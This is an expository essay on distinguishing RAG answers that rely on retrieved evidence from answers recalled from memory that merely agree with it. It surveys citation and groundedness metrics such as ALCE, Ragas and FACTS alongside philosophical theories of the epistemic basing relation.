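# Distinguishing answers based on retrieved evidence from answers that merely agree with it

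## What is the difference between relying on a source and agreeing with it?

When someone gives a language model a document and asks a question that the document answers, the model can arrive at the correct reply in more than one way. It relies on the document if it takes the answer from there, and merely agrees with the document if it gives an answer it learned during training that happens to match. The reader can see the same words in both cases.

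Epistemologists, who study knowledge and justified belief, have long examined the same difference in people. A person can have a good reason for a belief but hold it for a different one. The belief then lacks what philosophers call the basing relation to the good reason.

### Memory, retrieval and citations

Training adjusts a model's weights, the many numbers inside it, until the model predicts a large body of text well. In the process, a good deal of factual knowledge ends up in the weights. What a model can state from its weights alone is called parametric memory, because weights are also known as parameters. A closed-book answer is one the model gives with no document in its input.

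*SimpleQA Verified* (Haas, Yona and colleagues, 2025) has 1,000 short questions that measure this kind of recall, such as the longitude of Lilongwe and the number of games Matija Radović played for the Hofstra Pride in the 2017–18 season. To keep the set hard, the researchers removed questions that all the leading models of the day got right. The best model they tested, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 55.6 out of 100 on a measure that combines its success rate over all the questions with its success rate over those it attempted. Models recall more now. Artificial Analysis, an independent firm, has a recall test called *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, with different questions from fields such as law, health and business. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 answers 79% of them correctly, even after the firm removed questions that had become too easy.

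Memory of this kind still has gaps, and it goes out of date. Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) is the usual remedy: a search component fetches passages from an outside collection, and the model answers with those passages in its input. Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*, gave the method its name. They cut the December 2018 edition of Wikipedia into 21 million chunks of 100 words. One network, the retriever, turned the question and each chunk into lists of numbers and picked the five or ten chunks whose numbers best fitted those of the question. A second network, the generator, received the question joined to a chunk and wrote the answer. In the simpler of their two versions, the probability of an answer is roughly

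p(y | x) ≈ Σ p(z | x) · p(y | x, z)

where x is the question, y the answer and z one of the retrieved chunks. The factor p(z | x) is the retriever's estimate of how relevant the chunk is, p(y | x, z) is the probability that the generator writes y with that chunk in its input, and the sum runs over the retrieved chunks.

The generator computes p(y | x, z) with all its weights, so the probability depends on both the retrieved chunk and whatever the weights hold about the question, and it doesn't show how much each contributed. On one standard question set, the system of Lewis and colleagues gave the right answer 11.8% of the time when none of the retrieved chunks contained it. Clues in the chunks may account for some of those answers, but the model's memory presumably contributed to them too.

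Commercial systems commonly add inline citations, but these don't necessarily record where an answer came from. OpenAI's web search tool includes them by default, along with data giving the address, title and location of each cited source. The model may write the citations itself as part of its answer, and OpenAI's *citation formatting* guide tells developers to instruct the model to do this in a fixed syntax. According to Anthropic's *Citations* documentation, citations made with that feature are "guaranteed to contain valid pointers to the provided documents". This usefully rules out references to documents that don't exist, but it doesn't guarantee that the model used the cited text to produce its answer.

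### One answer, five histories

The test by Haas and colleagues includes a question about the day, month and year of the Algerian artist Mohammed Racim's birth, which was 24 June 1896. This is a useful example because a model could plausibly have memorized the date or not.

Suppose a retriever finds an encyclopaedia entry with the sentence "Mohammed Racim, born in Algiers on 24 June 1896, painted miniatures, as did his brother Omar." The model replies that Racim was born on 24 June 1896 and cites the entry. The entry supports the reply because, if the entry is true, it gives good reason to accept the reply. Support is a relation between the two texts, so anyone can check it by reading them. Whether the model relied on the entry depends on how it produced the reply. It relied on the entry if it took the date from there. The model could have produced the same reply and citation in at least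 five ways.

1. Reading. The model takes the date from the entry. Its memory holds no birth date for Racim, and without the entry it would have guessed or declined to answer.
2. Recall. Memory supplies the date, just as it would have done closed-book, and the entry plays no part. Had memory failed, the entry would not have helped either, perhaps because it lay buried in a very long input. The citation comes afterwards, attached to a passage that fits (post-rationalisation is the usual word for this).
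3. Both. The model reads the date and also recalls it. Both routes are at work, and either alone would have been enough. Philosophers of causation call this overdetermination.
4. Recall with a standby. Memory supplies the date and the entry contributes nothing to it. But if memory had come up empty, the model would have taken the date from the entry. The term for this is preemption: one cause does the work while another stands ready.
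5. Triggered recall. Closed-book, the model would not have come up with the date. The entry mentions the brother, Omar, and his name sets off the memory of some biographical article from the training data, birth date included. The words "24 June 1896" in the entry go unused.

Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) illustrate the difference between reading and recall in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* with a simple question, the capital of Germany. A model may cite a document for "Berlin" because it got the answer there, or because it already had the answer and the document agrees. As they point out, the output is identical in both cases, so inspecting it can't show which one happened.

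Something close to triggered recall appeared in the first RAG system. Lewis and colleagues had their model write a quiz clue about Ernest Hemingway, and it named two of his novels. For each word, they could compute the probability the model assigned to each retrieved chunk being its source. At the start of a title, the chunk containing that title stood out. After the first piece of the title, the probabilities flattened, as if it no longer mattered which chunk the model was using. They then gave the words "The Sun" to the same kind of generator without any retrieval, and it completed the title *The Sun Also Rises*. They interpreted this as the passage prompting the model to recall a title already stored in its weights. The example doesn't fit case 5 exactly, since the opening of the title may well have come from the passage. But it suggests that a model can start a phrase by drawing on a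 passage and finish it from memory, in which case even the list of five is a simplification.

A match between answer and passage is also weaker evidence of reliance than it looks, because the passage and the model's memory often come from the same source. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025), a set of factuality tests, required that Wikipedia explicitly support every answer in its test of memory, because models had probably been trained on Wikipedia. If so, a RAG system that searches Wikipedia retrieves text much like what its generator has already learned. On such questions, answer and passage would probably match often, whether or not the model used the passage.

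### Having a reason and believing for that reason

In *On the Relationship between Propositional and Doxastic Justification*, Turri imagines two jurors at the trial of a Mr Mansour, who is guilty. Both pay close attention to the same evidence, which gives them good reason to think him guilty. Miss Knowit believes he is guilty because of the evidence, while Miss Not believes it because he looks suspicious. Only Miss Knowit knows that he is guilty.

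Silva and Oliveira, in *Propositional Justification and Doxastic Justification*, trace the distinction to the philosopher Roderick Firth, who drew it in 1978. By the common definitions they give, a person has propositional justification for a claim if she has sufficient reasons to believe it, whether or not she believes it. Her belief is doxastically justified if she has those reasons and the belief is appropriately connected to them. Both jurors have propositional justification, but Miss Not lacks the connection, as does anyone who has excellent reasons for a belief but holds it on a whim.

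Most epistemologists take the connection to be the basing relation, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Basing Relation* defines as the relation between a reason and a belief when the reason is one for which the person holds the belief. Philosophers disagree about what this relation consists of. Some explain it by the reason causing the belief, some add what the reason would have caused in other circumstances, and some explain it by the believer's opinion that the reason is a good one.

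Some causes of a belief are not a basis for it. The survey article *Epistemic Reasons II* contrasts Bobby, who expects to meet an old friend again on the basis of a fortune cookie, with Jessie, whose brain lesion has made some beliefs pop into her head. Bobby has a reason for his belief, though a poor one, while Jessie has no reason for hers, even though the lesion is a reason why she has them. Omar's name in case 5 is somewhat similar to the lesion, because it helps produce the date but is not evidence for it.

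Basing a belief on good evidence may not be enough either, because the evidence can be used badly. Turri adds the example of Miss Improper, who infers Mansour's guilt from his motive, his threats, the eyewitnesses and the fingerprints, but thinks these facts make guilt likely because of what she saw in her tea leaves. A model could fail in a comparable way by finding the right entry but misreading it, for example by copying the wrong brother's birth date.

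In the Racim example, the entry plays the role of the trial evidence. In all five cases it is available to the model and supports the reply, and only the way the model produces the reply varies. The comparison concerns only replies and how they are produced, so it doesn't require a view on whether models have beliefs. It is imperfect because Miss Not's ground is a bad one, whereas a model's memory is often quite good. In case 2, the date may come from a reliable encyclopaedia in the training data, possibly an earlier copy of the same entry, so the reply may still have a good basis. The citation is misleading, though, because the cited text played no part in producing the date.

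### When the source changes

Bondy and Carter remark in *Well-Founded Belief* that bad reasons don't make a belief false, and Miss Not is right about Mansour. Someone who cares only about today's verdict has little reason to prefer Miss Knowit's. The difference shows when the evidence changes. Silva and Oliveira cite Thomas Kelly's suggestion that a person's actual reasons for a belief show in the conditions under which they would keep it. If the eyewitnesses withdraw and the fingerprints turn out to be a laboratory error, Miss Knowit will reconsider, but Miss Not won't, because Mansour will still look just as suspicious.

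All five replies are equally true and have equally good citations. Now suppose that an archivist finds Racim's birth certificate, which gives a different year, and the encyclopaedia corrects its entry. A model that was reading (case 1) gives the new date. A model that was recalling (case 2) gives the old one, perhaps citing an entry that now contradicts it. In case 3 the two routes now lead to different dates, and the description of the case doesn't settle which one the model gives. In case 4 the standby doesn't help, because memory still supplies a date, though the wrong one. In case 5 Omar's name is still in the entry and still triggers the old date.

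Reliance is not good in itself, because a model that follows corrections will also follow errors. Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2026) stress in *RAG-Stress* that a model can be well grounded in its evidence and still be wrong. But a user who knows that the model relied on the entry knows that correcting the entry will correct the answer.

Memory can also become outdated because the world has changed. Lewis and colleagues listed 82 political offices whose holders had changed between December 2016 and December 2018, and asked their system who held each one, first with a copy of Wikipedia from the earlier date and then with one from the later. With the 2016 copy it named 70% of the 2016 leaders correctly, and with the 2018 copy 68% of the 2018 leaders. When the copy and the leaders were from different years, accuracy fell to 12% (2018 copy, 2016 leaders) and 4% (2016 copy, 2018 leaders). The answers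 largely followed the copy of Wikipedia, so for most of these questions the system was evidently not answering from memory. The 70% alone would not have shown this, because a model that had memorised the 2016 leaders could have scored as well, even with a supporting passage in its input every time.

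## What do current groundedness scores measure?

Developers of RAG systems often check answers with a groundedness score, which is meant to show how closely an answer follows the retrieved passages. Common scores differ in who judges each answer and how finely they divide it, but they all measure how well the passages support the answer.

For example, suppose the model writes a longer reply about Racim and cites the encyclopaedia entry after each sentence: "Mohammed Racim was born in Algiers on 24 June 1896. He painted miniatures, as did his brother Omar. He taught in Algiers." The reply makes five claims, about his place of birth, his date of birth, his miniatures, his brother's miniatures and his teaching. The entry supports the first four but doesn't mention teaching, so it doesn't support the fifth, which may still be true.

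### Scoring one reply

Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models*, proposed a test for human judges called Attributable to Identified Sources (AIS). A statement s is attributable to a source P if a generic hearer would affirm, with a chosen level of confidence, the sentence "According to P, s". The statement must make sense by itself, so a hearer given "He taught in Algiers" judges a paraphrase that fills in the missing context, "Mohammed Racim taught in Algiers".

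The source needn't contain the statement word for word. Their example is the statement that George Harrison was 25 when his album *Wonderwall Music* came out. A paragraph that gives his birth date (February 1943) and the album's release date (November 1968) passes the test, even though the hearer has to work out his age from the dates.

In their trials, annotators first read an output without its source and decided whether they could understand it. They then saw the source and judged whether it fully supported all the information in the output. Five people rated each output, and one unsupported detail was enough for it to fail. The Racim reply would fail because its detail about teaching is unsupported.

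Human ratings are expensive, so later scores leave the judging to a model. Gao, Yen and colleagues (2023), in *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations*, built a benchmark called ALCE around an entailment classifier, a model trained to decide whether one text follows from another. Write φ(p, s) = 1 if the classifier finds that passage p entails sentence s, and 0 otherwise. For a sentence s that cites a set of passages C,

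citation recall = 1 if C is not empty and φ(C, s) = 1, and 0 otherwise

where the classifier reads all the passages in C joined together. Averaging over the sentences gives the recall of the answer. The Racim reply has three sentences and the entry entails two of them, so its recall is 2/3.

Citation precision penalises superfluous citations. A citation c is irrelevant if it doesn't entail the sentence by itself and the other citations entail the sentence without it:

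φ(c, s) = 0 and φ(C without c, s) = 1

A citation scores 1 if its sentence has a recall of 1 and the citation is not irrelevant, and 0 otherwise. The three citations in the Racim reply score 1, 1 and 0, so precision is also 2/3. If the second sentence had also cited an article on the port of Algiers, that citation would score 0 and precision would fall to 2/4.

A sentence can contain several claims, which makes it a rather coarse unit. The software that Es, James and colleagues (2023) present in *Ragas* counts claims instead. It prompts a language model to break the answer into short statements, and then prompts it to decide for each one whether the retrieved passages support it. The resulting score, which they call faithfulness, is

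F = |V| / |S|

where |S| is the number of statements in the answer and |V| the number that the passages support. For the Racim reply, F = 4/5 = 0.8.

### The scores in use in 2026

These three definitions date from 2023 or earlier, but the Ragas score still appears in new guides and software. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) includes sample code for it. *ragR* (2026), a package for the statistical language R, computes it and three other Ragas-based scores, again using a language model as judge.

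According to the survey *Large Language Model Sourcing* (2025), some researchers have proposed scoring citations with language models instead of ALCE's classifier, and others score individual claims rather than sentences. *Seeing Through the MiRAGE* (2025) extends claim-level faithfulness and citation scoring to images, audio and video.

For comparing models, there is Google DeepMind's FACTS Grounding. Jacovi, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard*, introduced it with 1,719 prompts. Each combines a document of up to 32,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) with a request and an instruction to answer from the document alone. The second version, which *The FACTS Leaderboard* describes, keeps the prompts but has new judges, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5. A judge passes a response only if every claim that needs grounding has it. The judges also fail responses that don't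 properly address the request, since a model could otherwise do well by writing something too vague to be wrong. With J judges and N responses,

score = (1/J) Σⱼ (1/N) Σᵢ gᵢⱼ · eᵢ

where gᵢⱼ is 1 if judge j finds response i fully grounded, and eᵢ is 1 if the response adequately addresses the request. In the December 2025 results the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 74.2%. By March 2026 GPT-5.2 was in the lead with 76.2%, according to a newsletter by Doroshenko.

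The Racim reply would count as a failure on this benchmark, so it scores 0.8, 0.67 or 0, depending on whether the method counts claims, sentences or whole responses.

### Same texts, same score

Now take the short reply that gives only Racim's date of birth. Whichever of its five possible histories it has, from reading to triggered recall, the question, the entry, the reply and the citation are the same. Every score described above depends on these texts alone:

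score = f(question, passages, answer)

where the answer includes any citations. Identical texts therefore get identical scores. Here the score is a perfect one, whether or not the model relied on the entry. A judge model with some randomness in it may give different verdicts on different runs, but its verdicts vary in the same way for all five cases, so the variation carries no information about which case it is.

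A more accurate judge wouldn't change this. Even a judge that never made a mistake about support would give all five replies the same verdict, and that verdict would be correct, because the entry does support the date. Current judges do have room to improve. When FACTS compared its judges with human ratings of 320 responses, Gemini 2.5 Flash agreed with the humans on 76% of them and GPT-5 on 72%. About 79% of the responses were grounded, so a judge that passed everything would have agreed more often. However, FACTS chose its judges by a measure that gives grounded and ungrounded responses equal weight, and these two did best on it.

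In one of Gao and colleagues' experiments, ChatGPT answered questions without being shown any retrieved passages, so its answers could not have relied on them. A search model then cited the best-matching passage out of 100 for each statement. Citation recall was still 26.7% on a set of ambiguous factual questions, 15.5% on questions that call for an explanation, and 10.0% on questions whose answer is a list. When ChatGPT was given five passages and cited them itself, citation recall was 73.6%, 51.1% and 20.5%, respectively.

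The gap suggests that a high average score is some evidence of reliance on the passages, but this doesn't extend to a single supported statement, because the closed-book answers also contained supported statements. The gap may also depend on how good the search is. Gao and colleagues found that the closed-book answers were often correct but worded unlike any retrieved passage, which made it hard to find a match. A better search would presumably have raised the closed-book score without making ChatGPT's answers depend on the passages.

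The main evidence for the Ragas score has a related limitation. Es and colleagues tested it on questions about 50 Wikipedia pages, all covering events after the reported end of ChatGPT's training data. ChatGPT answered each question once with the page's introduction in its input and once without it, and human annotators picked the more faithful answer. The Ragas score matched their choice 95% of the time. But ChatGPT was unlikely to know about these events from memory, so most of the answers it gave without the introduction were probably also unsupported by the page. The test shows that the score is good at detecting unsupported answers, but not whether it can distinguish answers based on the page from correct answers recalled from memory.

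Jacovi and colleagues require more than support from the document. They write that a model taking their test "should also avoid drawing upon any pre-training knowledge", and they acknowledge that their documents, which come from the web, may be in the training data. Yet their judges see only the request, the document and the response. They can check whether the document supports everything in the response, but not whether the model followed the instruction to use the document alone. For many of the tasks, memory is an unlikely source, since it would be hard to summarise the results of a particular medical study without reading it. The choice of tasks, rather than the score, is therefore a decent reason to think that models rely on the documents in this benchmark.

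An answer sometimes contains clues to where it came from. For example, if it repeats a strange misprint from the passage, the model probably copied it. None of these scores is based on such clues, though, and a correct date doesn't contain any.

### What a support score is good for

Support is still worth measuring. On the explanation questions in ALCE, even the best models lacked complete citation support about half the time, which matters to anyone who uses the citations to check an answer. Computing a support score doesn't require access to a model's internals, and readers can act on the result. In the Racim reply, the reader can confirm four claims by opening the entry and knows to look elsewhere for the fifth. This may be enough for someone who only needs a source to back a statement, and it is fair to ask whether groundedness should require more.

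A lack of support is also evidence that the model didn't rely on the source. The model can't have gotten the claim that Racim taught in Algiers from the entry, unless it misinterpreted something there. But when a source does support a statement, the model may or may not have relied on it. Wallat and colleagues therefore treat support as necessary but not sufficient for citation faithfulness, which also requires that the cited document causally affected the statement.

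### Backing an answer and producing it

Worledge, Shen and colleagues (2023), in *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models*, distinguish two relations that researchers call "attribution." Corroborative attribution identifies the sources that support an output, while contributive attribution identifies the sources that influenced the model in producing it. In their notation, v_corr(z, s) is 1 if source s corroborates output z and 0 otherwise, and vᴹ_cont(z, s) is a number between 0 and 1 for how important s was to model M in producing z.

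Only the contributive measure is defined in terms of the model. Worledge and colleagues point out that the same corroborative sources would therefore still apply if another model produced the same output. This also holds in the five Racim cases, where a single model could have produced its output in several ways.

The usual terms blur this distinction. Es and colleagues describe faithfulness as the answer being "grounded in the given context", but they measure whether the context supports the answer. The survey *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Natural Language Processing* (2024) lists "Answer Faithfulness (Groundedness)" as a single item. In research on explaining models, however, a faithful explanation is one that reflects how the model actually reached its output, and Wallat and colleagues apply the word to citations in this sense. A developer could therefore truthfully report a faithfulness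 score of 0.95 for a system that answers almost entirely from memory, if its memory agrees with the passages.

Worledge and colleagues define contribution mainly for training data. Under their definition, a source contributed to an answer if the same model, trained without that source, would have given an answer with a different meaning. Suppose a model gives the Moon's diameter as 3,475 kilometres. A page in its training data contributed if the model would have answered "at least 3,000 kilometres" without it, but not if the model would have answered "3,475,000 metres", which means the same as the original answer.

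For a passage in the input, they suggest asking instead what the output would have been without the passage. Several methods already estimate how much each part of the input contributed to the output, including the four that Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026) test in *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*. Contribution in this sense is closer to reliance than support is, but it isn't the same as reliance. In triggered recall, the entry contributes to the reply by mentioning Omar, even though the model doesn't use the date in the entry.

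## When does a reason cause a belief in the right way?

In triggered recall, the entry helps to produce the reply, but the model doesn't take the reply from the entry. Similarly, a reason can help to cause a belief that a person holds for some other reason, so philosophers who explain basing by causation need to say which causes count.

### Starting a belief and keeping it

The simplest causal account is that a belief is based on a reason if the reason causes the belief. On this account, Miss Knowit's belief that Mansour is guilty is based on the trial evidence because her grasp of the evidence caused it. According to Schönherr, philosophers have called the view that basing requires a causal connection the "standard" account.

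Turri, in *Believing For a Reason*, notes that the causal view had become the default with surprisingly little argument, and he offers one. Suppose you think a juror believes the defendant is guilty because of an eyewitness, and then learn that the testimony made no difference to whether she believes it or how strongly. You would conclude that the testimony was not her reason. Turri adds the example of Butch, a master butcher who can judge the weight of meat by eye. Butch sees a slab on a scale that reads 25 pounds, and can also see from the slab itself that it weighs 25 pounds, but he forms his belief for only one of these reasons. Something must explain which one it is, and the obvious explanation is that only one of them produced the belief. Some philosophers still deny that a reason has to cause a belief, usually because of a case about a superstitious lawyer who recognises good evidence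 but can be convinced only by his cards.

"Cause" can mean an originating cause, which brings a belief into existence, or a sustaining cause, which keeps it there, as a rope keeps a hanging plant at its height. An originating cause can stop sustaining a belief when people forget their evidence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of the belief that tigers are native to Asia. Most people who hold this belief can't remember how they learned it, so whatever book or teacher first convinced them no longer sustains it. If only sustaining causes can be a belief's basis, this belief has apparently lost its basis, though few people would call it unjustified.

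One response is to count originating causes, so that the belief is still based on the forgotten book. The belief then depends on a reason the person no longer has, which some philosophers find hard to accept. Another response is that she has a reason now, because she feels sure about the tigers and such feelings have been reliable in the past. Alvin Goldman, who raised the problem of forgotten evidence, replied that this explanation is incomplete, because someone who picked up the belief from a disreputable source, and forgot that too, might feel just as sure.

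A belief's origin doesn't fully determine what it is based on either. McCain (2011), in *The interventionist account of causation and the basing relation*, points out that a person may form a belief for a bad reason, later acquire good ones and go on believing because of them. If Miss Not stopped caring about Mansour's looks and the fingerprints kept her convinced, her belief would from then on be based on the fingerprints.

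In a 1989 book, Paul Moser chose sustaining causes and added a requirement of awareness. *Recent Work On The Basing Relation* (Korcz, 1997) examines his definition, in which a belief is based on a justifying reason if two things sustain it "in a nondeviant manner": the person's acceptance of the reason, and her associating the reason with what she believes. To associate them, she must at some time have been directly aware that the reason supports the belief. She needn't have put this into words, just as she can be aware of her thirst before she thinks "I'm thirsty". The awareness must also have left her disposed to think of this reason when she attends only to her evidence for the belief.

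Korcz objects that people often base beliefs on evidence without noticing that it supports them. Someone who reads in an astronomy textbook that the sun has spots may realise only later that her belief also rested on the textbook being reliable. Korcz also imagines a bar that feeds its customers subliminal messages about hot pretzels. The customers come to believe that the bar sells pretzels, and Korcz thinks we might say they know this if they respond to such messages reliably. The textbook is the better example, because a defender of Moser could reply that the messages merely cause the customers' belief, much as a brain lesion might.

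A further difficulty is the word "nondeviant". McCain complains that putting it into the definition acknowledges a problem without making any progress on it.

### Sylvia and the cup of tea

A case by Alvin Plantinga, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, illustrates the problem. A man suddenly sees Sylvia and believes that he sees her. This rattles him so much that he drops his tea and scalds his leg, and he comes to believe that his leg hurts. His belief about Sylvia helped cause his belief about his leg, but her presence is not his evidence that his leg hurts. He believes that because he can feel the pain.

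Philosophers call this a deviant causal chain. Such chains raise problems well beyond the theory of belief, and Turri mentions murder as an example. A nephew who plans to poison his uncle might be so nervous about the plan that he accidentally runs the uncle over on his way to buy the poison. His intention to kill would have caused the death he intended, but he wouldn't have murdered anyone.

Requiring a reason to be the last cause before the belief would exclude Al's case, because his chain has many steps. Turri thinks this excludes too much, since electrical and chemical events in the body probably always come between an experience and a belief. A better requirement would be that no other *mental* state comes between them. This still excludes Al's case, because his pain comes between Sylvia and the belief about his leg, but Turri has another counterexample. Wilt's belief that his lettuce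 has wilted directly causes him, through a random malfunction in his brain, to believe that the Patriots will win twelve games this season. No other mental state intervenes, yet the lettuce is surely not his reason for the prediction.

### McCain: switching causes on and off

McCain uses the philosopher James Woodward's theory of causation, in which a cause is something that an ideal experimenter could use to change its effect. The experimenter intervenes by setting one factor to a chosen value without affecting the outcome by any other route.

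McCain uses the example of a fire to explain the kinds of cause he needs. Someone plants an incendiary device in a room full of oxygen, but the device fails. A short circuit in the wiring then makes a spark, which starts a fire.

A *direct cause* is a factor that could change the outcome while the experimenter holds every other listed factor fixed at some value. The spark is a direct cause of the fire. The short circuit is not, because once the experimenter has fixed whether there is a spark, changing the wiring doesn't affect the fire. The device is a direct cause even though it failed, because with oxygen in the room but no short circuit or spark, whether it worked would determine whether there was a fire.

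An *actual cause* is, roughly, a factor whose actual value made a difference to what happened. The short circuit is an actual cause because there would have been no spark or fire without it. The device is not an actual cause, because the room would have burned whether or not it worked.

McCain then proposes that a person's belief is based on her reasons, in the sense that justification requires, if at the time in question:

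1. each of the reasons is a direct cause of the belief;
2. each of them is an actual cause of the belief;
3. the reasons together would be enough to keep her believing if the experimenter switched off every other direct cause.

The third condition concerns the strength of the reasons. Suppose Miss Knowit also dislikes Mansour, which also inclines her to think him guilty. If the evidence would convince her without the dislike, her belief is still based on the evidence, even if the dislike would have been enough by itself. If the evidence alone would leave her undecided, her belief isn't based on it in the required sense. McCain thinks the condition must allow for suspect influences because they probably affect a large share of ordinary beliefs.

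If we hold Al's pain fixed and remove his belief that he sees Sylvia, he still believes that his leg hurts. The belief about Sylvia is therefore not a direct cause and fails the first condition, while his pain meets all three conditions. The account also works when an indirect causal chain stays within the mind. In another of McCain's cases, Sally has good reasons for a belief, but they only make her think about how much she likes butterflies, and that thought causes the belief. Her reasons are not direct causes, so her belief isn't based on them.

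Requiring directness has the drawback, which McCain accepts, that basing doesn't carry along a chain of inference. His example uses letters, but here is an everyday version. Sally believes that it is raining and that rain means the match is off, so she infers that the match is off. She also believes that the trains will be quiet if the match is off, so she infers that they will be. Once the experimenter fixes her belief about the match, removing her belief about the rain makes no difference to her belief about the trains. Her belief about the trains is therefore not based on the rain, though she might well mention the rain if someone asked her about the trains.

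McCain replies that Sally's belief about the trains still depends on the rain for its justification. It is justified only if her belief about the match is, and that belief must be based on her reasons for it. This seems a reasonable answer, and McCain could also define a looser kind of basing that holds whenever every link in a chain is a case of basing. Sally's chain would meet that definition, but Al's still wouldn't, because dropping a cup isn't a belief and isn't based on anything.

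A more serious worry is that evidence may never be a direct cause of belief. Flowerree, in *Infection and Directness in the Interventionist Account of the Basing Relation*, points out that any body of evidence supports countless beliefs that people never form. Something more has to happen before a person forms one, such as that she considers the question and it then seems to her that the answer is yes. But if the experimenter fixes how things seem to her, changing the evidence no longer changes the belief, so evidence always fails McCain's first condition. In *A Theory of Evidence and Well-Founded Belief*, Syndicate's online symposium on his later book, McCain doubts that all beliefs form this way and adds that, if they do, seemings can themselves count as evidence. Flowerree replies that seemings would then be the only evidence on which anyone could base a belief.

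The dispute is partly about which factors belong on the experimenter's list. If the list left out Al's pain, his belief about Sylvia would count as a direct cause of his belief about his leg. If it included every small step leading to a belief, ordinary evidence would no longer count as a direct cause. McCain says the list should consist mainly of mental states, such as beliefs and perceptions, because they can justify a belief or count against it. This is sensible, but it means that choosing the list already relies on an understanding of what can serve as a reason.

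The third condition has a similar difficulty. Flowerree imagines Chet, an employer who correctly judges that an applicant called Trayvon has a poor file, but who would have judged the same file differently under a Caucasian name. McCain answers that Chet's racism is a further cause, without which the evidence would not have led Chet to his belief. Flowerree replies that the bias may be part of how Chet weighs evidence, in which case there is no separate cause to remove.

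McCain also offers a general definition of basing, which covers good and bad grounds and keeps only the requirements that causation be direct and actual. If the list contains only Wilt's mental states, his belief about the lettuce seems to meet both requirements. In a related case, Sally's good reasons cause a belief by a deviant path through her brain, and McCain accepts that she bases the belief on them. In his view, strange behaviour in the brain doesn't matter as long as the right mental states cause the belief. That may be acceptable for good reasons like Sally's, but it is difficult to accept for Wilt's belief about the lettuce.

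### Turri: habits of thought

Turri thinks Wilt's case goes wrong because the belief comes from a quirk, not from a way of thinking characteristic of him. His account distinguishes outcomes that manifest a disposition from outcomes that merely happen because of it. When a baby knocks a glass to the floor and it shatters, the shattering manifests the glass's fragility. When a diner catches a falling carafe because he knows that glass is fragile, the carafe stays whole because of its fragility, but staying whole doesn't manifest that fragility. Similarly, when a microwave oven boils a cup of water in the normal way, the boiling manifests the oven's power to boil water, but it doesn't if the oven's wiring catches fire and the fire boils the water.

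Turri defines a cognitive trait as a disposition or habit of forming or sustaining beliefs and similar attitudes in certain circumstances. People habitually trust their senses and what others tell them, and they have habitual patterns of reasoning, including some bad ones. A reason is one for which a person holds a belief if and only if the reason's *causing* the belief manifests at least some of her cognitive traits.

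Al has the habit of believing that he is in pain when he feels pain, and the last step of his causal chain manifests that habit. Turri replies that one such link isn't enough. The baseball player Ken Griffey's athleticism might produce a spectacular catch that inspires a spectator to train and eventually make a fine catch of his own, but the spectator's catch doesn't manifest Griffey's athleticism. Similarly, the whole relation between Al's belief about Sylvia and his belief about his leg must manifest a trait. Al has no disposition to treat Sylvia's presence as a sign that he is in pain, so his case doesn't meet this requirement. Wilt's case doesn't meet it either, because a random malfunction isn't a habit.

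This account has some advantages over McCain's. It doesn't require directness, so Turri can allow that Sally's belief about the rain is among her reasons for her belief about the trains. It also covers reasons that people can't put into words, as when a shepherd judges that a storm is coming because the sky looks *that* way.

Turri treats manifesting as a basic notion, however, and doesn't explain what it is. He argues that people understand it well enough to sort cases like the glass and the oven. He admits that people also understand believing for a reason well enough to sort cases, so one could ask why they need a theory of it. He answers that the theory places basing in a wider pattern, alongside fragile glasses and working ovens. This improves our understanding of basing, but it helps little when people disagree about whether a belief manifests a trait.

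Ye gives such a case in *A Doxastic-Causal Theory of Epistemic Basing*. Joe always runs when he believes he is late for class, and whenever he runs, he believes he is running. He therefore has a settled habit of believing he is running when he believes he is late. One day he believes he is late, runs, and believes he is running. By Turri's definition, the way the first belief causes the second seems to manifest a cognitive trait. But Joe doesn't base his belief that he is running on the evidence that he is late.

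Turri might answer that Joe's habit is of the wrong kind. Turri describes Al as lacking a disposition to *trust* that Sylvia's presence indicates pain, and Joe doesn't treat being late as an indication that he is running either. This answer looks right, but it relies on the idea of treating one thing as a sign of another, which Ye puts at the centre of basing.

### Ye: why the reason has its effect

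Ye argues that deviance depends on why a reason causes a belief, not on the causal path that McCain and Turri both focus on. Ye proposes that a belief is based on a reason if and only if the reason causes the belief, and does so because the person believes that the reason supports the belief.

In basing, a reason causes a belief because the person believes that the reason supports the conclusion. This "because" is itself causal, so one cause explains why another has its effect. Ye explains this with the philosopher Fred Dretske's distinction between triggering and structuring causes. When someone presses a mouse button and something happens on the screen, the press is the triggering cause. The engineers who built the computer are a structuring cause, since they set it up so that pressing the button would have that effect. In basing, the reason is the triggering cause, and the person's belief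 that it supports the conclusion is part of what set her up to respond to it.

Al doesn't believe that seeing Sylvia supports the claim that his leg hurts, so no such belief can explain why seeing her led him to believe it. His belief about his leg is therefore not based on Sylvia's presence. The same goes for Joe and, presumably, for Wilt. The length of the chain doesn't matter, so Sally can base her belief about the trains on the rain, provided she sees the connection.

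Ye also explains why it isn't enough that the reason and the belief about support both cause the conclusion. Ye compares this arrangement to Moser's. Suppose a woman thinks that the room is hot, and that this supports the claim that she is perspiring. The two thoughts excite her, the excitement makes her perspire, and she notices the perspiration and believes that she is perspiring. Both thoughts helped cause her belief, but its basis is what she feels on her skin. Moser could exclude the case only with the word "nondeviant". Ye excludes it because the belief about support didn't give the thought about the room its power to produce the conclusion.

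A variant of the example is also a problem for Ye's account. Suppose the woman has long believed that a hot room is evidence that she is perspiring, and that this belief has made her so self-conscious that the thought of a hot room now makes her sweat. She thinks that the room is hot, breaks into a sweat, feels it and believes that she is perspiring. Her belief about support now explains why the thought of the hot room leads to the conclusion, as Ye requires. Yet she still reaches that conclusion because she feels the sweat. Ye would apparently have to add that the belief about support must do its structuring in the right way, and then explain what that way is.

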